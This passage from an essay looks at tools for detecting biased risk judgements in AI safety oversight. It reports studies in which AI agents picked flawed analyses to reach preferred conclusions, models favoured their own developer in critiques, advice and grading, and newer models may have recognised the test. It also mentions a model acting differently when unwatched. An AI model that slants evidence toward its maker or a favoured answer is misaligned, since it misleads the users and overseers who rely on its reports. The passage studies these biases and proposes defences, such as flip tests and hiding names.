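Forethought proposes a public version called *reliability tracking*. Software would collect a person's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did, then rate the person on each type. Someone might turn out to be accurate about cybersecurity but regularly too alarmed, or too relaxed, about biology. For vague statements, Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. It estimates that the process would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person.

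People would adapt to such a system. An overseer could protect her rating by predicting only what everybody expects, or by deleting old posts that proved wrong. Forethought suggests keeping track of who makes interesting claims and who deletes them.

Software can also look for suspicious patterns across many overseers. In Gujarat, auditors' dust readings clustered just below the legal limit. Evaluation results that clustered just below capability thresholds would be similarly suspicious, but each developer releases only a few frontier models a year, so the pattern would take a long time to detect.

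### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a tool reads 200 risk judgements, of which 20 are distorted. It catches 80% of the distorted ones and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| Total | 43 | 157 | 200 |

The tool flags 80% of distorted judgements and 15% of sound ones, but only 16 of its 43 flags, or 37%, are right. Sound judgements are nine times as common as distorted ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. A flag multiplies the starting odds of distortion, 1 to 9, by 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3, which gives odds of about 0.6 to 1.

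The tool still helps. A flagged judgement has a 37% chance of being distorted, compared with 10% before the search and about 2.5% for an unflagged one. That is enough to justify spending an hour on each of the 43 flagged judgements, but not to treat any of their authors as biased.

Cutting the share of undistorted judgements that are wrongly flagged from 15% to 5% would leave only nine wrong flags, and 64% of all flags would be right. Applying a second check with the original accuracy to only the 43 flagged judgements would leave about 13 true flags and 4 false ones, so about 76% would be right. But the two checks together would miss about 7 of the 20 distorted judgements, and the improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Two tools that both treat emotional language as a sign of bias would often make mistakes on the same reports.

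A human reviewer who sees a flag may also defer to it, which is the automation bias that the EU's AI Act warns about. To guard against this, the organiser could mix the 43 flagged judgements with 43 randomly chosen unflagged ones without telling the reviewer which are which. Reviewing both sets would also show whether the tool was missing much and avoid checking only one kind of answer.

Nobody knows how many real risk judgements are distorted, or how accurate a detector would be on them. An organiser could test a tool by taking sound reports and deleting some of the alarming findings from half of them and some of the reassuring findings from the other half. That would measure how well the tool catches omissions, though real overseers may distort their judgements in subtler ways.

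The overall error rate can also hide a bias in the tool. Suppose 90 of the 180 sound judgements are warnings and 90 are reassurances, and the tool wrongly flags 20% of the warnings and 10% of the reassurances. The total is still 27 false flags, but 18 fall on warnings and 9 on reassurances, so honest people who raise an alarm have to defend themselves twice as often as those who offer reassurance.

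### Whose model does the flagging?

A flagging tool built on an AI model can favor some conclusions before it sees the evidence. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, asked four AI agents to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, using invented health records that were identical except for the name of the exposure. Beforehand, all four had rated alcohol as the most likely cause and Covid vaccination as the least likely.

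The records contained a real harmful effect. Agents could hide it by adjusting for patients' later medical visits and medication, which is a mistake because the exposure may have affected those too. Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the exposure was labeled alcohol, but not when it was labeled vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the mistaken analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs.

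Someone with good evidence that vaccines don't cause throat cancer should want more proof before changing their mind. So Yang also made records with no harmful effect, in which the same mistake would make one appear. GLM-5.2 had made the mistake more often for vaccination in the first set of records. In the second set, it made the mistake in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. Its choice of method seemed to depend on which answer the method gave, which Yang calls suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the mistaken analysis in either set.

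Clearer instructions helped but did not fix the problem. When the task stated exactly which effect to measure and which measurements came after the exposure, GLM-5.2 found harm from vaccination in 46% of runs instead of 12%. It found harm from alcohol every time.

An agent asked to find biased reasoning in safety reviews might similarly begin with a view about how dangerous AI is, and look harder for faults in reviews that reach a different conclusion. Yang's system recorded every command the agents ran, and such records could help detect this bias. After first running the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one more command when the label was alcohol and more than four when it was vaccination. A company could likewise compare how many extra checks its human or AI reviewers run after alarming results and after reassuring ones.

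The model's developer may also have a stake in what the tool finds, as OpenAI would if it used its own model to look for bias in METR's reports about OpenAI. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies by asking them to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from four of the companies were easier on their own maker than on others. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of this favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Among the four companies whose models showed it, the newest models showed the least, which may be real progress or may mean that they recognised the test.

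These effects are too small to notice in a single conversation, but they could matter in a tool that reads thousands of pages, because every copy would be biased in the same direction.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues also found favouritism in practical advice (*Value Leakage*, 2026). A user with an interesting job asked for research that might help them decide whether to take a duller but better-paid one. When Anthropic was offering the new job, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how people can make their own jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Every paper cited could be real and relevant while the selection still favoured Anthropic, so the bias is hard to see in any one answer. Claude Fable 5 often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when the offer came from Anthropic, but most of the other models almost never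 did. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers warn against ranking the models on these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

In another of their experiments, AI agents chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them to different models. On mathematical proofs, the Claude agent chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company's label on everyday questions but not on proofs. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude but not for OpenAI's agent.

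Hiding names is therefore the most promising remedy, and Finke and Casper likewise found no favouritism when models graded answers without being told who had written them. Hiding a company's identity will be harder in safety reviews, because an account of a well-known incident identifies the company even without its name. An institute could use a rival's model, but that model might be biased against the company. It could also check whether several models agree, but in the cancer study the models' answers resembled one another more than the experts' did, so agreement among three models may be little better evidence than one model's judgment.

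Forethought recommends a *flip test*, which changes only the organisation's name in a text and checks whether the model's answer changes. An institute could run 100 critical passages through the tool twice, once naming the developer whose model powers it and once naming a rival. If the tool flagged 20 passages in the first run and 12 in the second, it would be biased in favour of its own developer, and the institute could detect this without knowing which criticisms were justified.

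*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that, when judging a comment's logic, people were more biased than language models by labels showing where the comment came from. An institute should therefore hide names from its human reviewers as well as from its models.

The choice of tool can also be hard to reverse. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that someone could build a tool that seems neutral but serves their agenda, and that people could keep trusting an early tool after better ones appear. It recommends tools that outsiders can audit, built by organisations whose incentives match the public's. The blog Policy Gradients raises a related worry that a model that favours an AI company could affect the work of thousands of government officials. An official who uses that company's model to summarise safety evidence might never read the original evidence.

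### Privacy, dissent and critics

Bak-Coleman and colleagues used only public data, but they did not release their dataset because they could not anonymize it well enough. AI evaluation is a smaller field, so a list of evaluators with their past employers and grants would identify nearly everyone even without names. People on such a list should be able to see and correct their entries, since a wrong match could lead to someone losing a job.

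More complete records would be more intrusive. The European Court of Auditors counts family and emotional ties among the sources of conflicts of interest. To detect a friendship or a romance, software would probably have to read private messages, and few good evaluators would accept that to join a panel. The private declarations suggested earlier would be less intrusive.

Text tools could do more harm to honest disagreement. Suppose a junior tester writes, "I can't prove it, but this model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, and it frightens me." A rhetoric tool would probably flag the sentence as emotional and unsupported, though it might be the most important one in the file. If she expects her manager to see the flag, she may leave the sentence out. Forethought describes a version for writers that marks ambiguous or misleading passages while they draft. A company could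 let testers use that version privately and share flags with others only on the final reasons for a decision, never on early warnings or internal messages.

A developer could also use the tool against its critics. At the 15% rate used above, someone who publishes 20 sound judgements a year would receive three false flags on average, and someone who publishes two would receive 0.3. Outside critics make many of their arguments in public, while company staff make many of theirs in confidential documents, so a search of public text would make the critics look worse even if both groups reasoned equally well. A campaign group could use the tool in the same way against a company scientist who blogs.

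An institute could reduce this risk by running the tool on everyone who contributes to a decision, whichever way they lean, and by reporting flags as a share of the judgements the tool checked. The person flagged should see each flag first and have a chance to answer it. Someone who works for neither the developer nor its critics should then decide whether the flag has merit. Flags that fail this review should not stay in a personnel file, where a later manager could count them without reading the answers.

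Forethought expects that people with poor ratings may sue, and suggests publishing the full method and making clear that the ratings only report the method's results. That may protect the publisher, but it won't do much for an evaluator whom a newspaper names alongside a false flag. When a flag survives review, someone else should first repeat the test or reassess the evidence, because that can correct the risk judgement without proving what the overseer was thinking.
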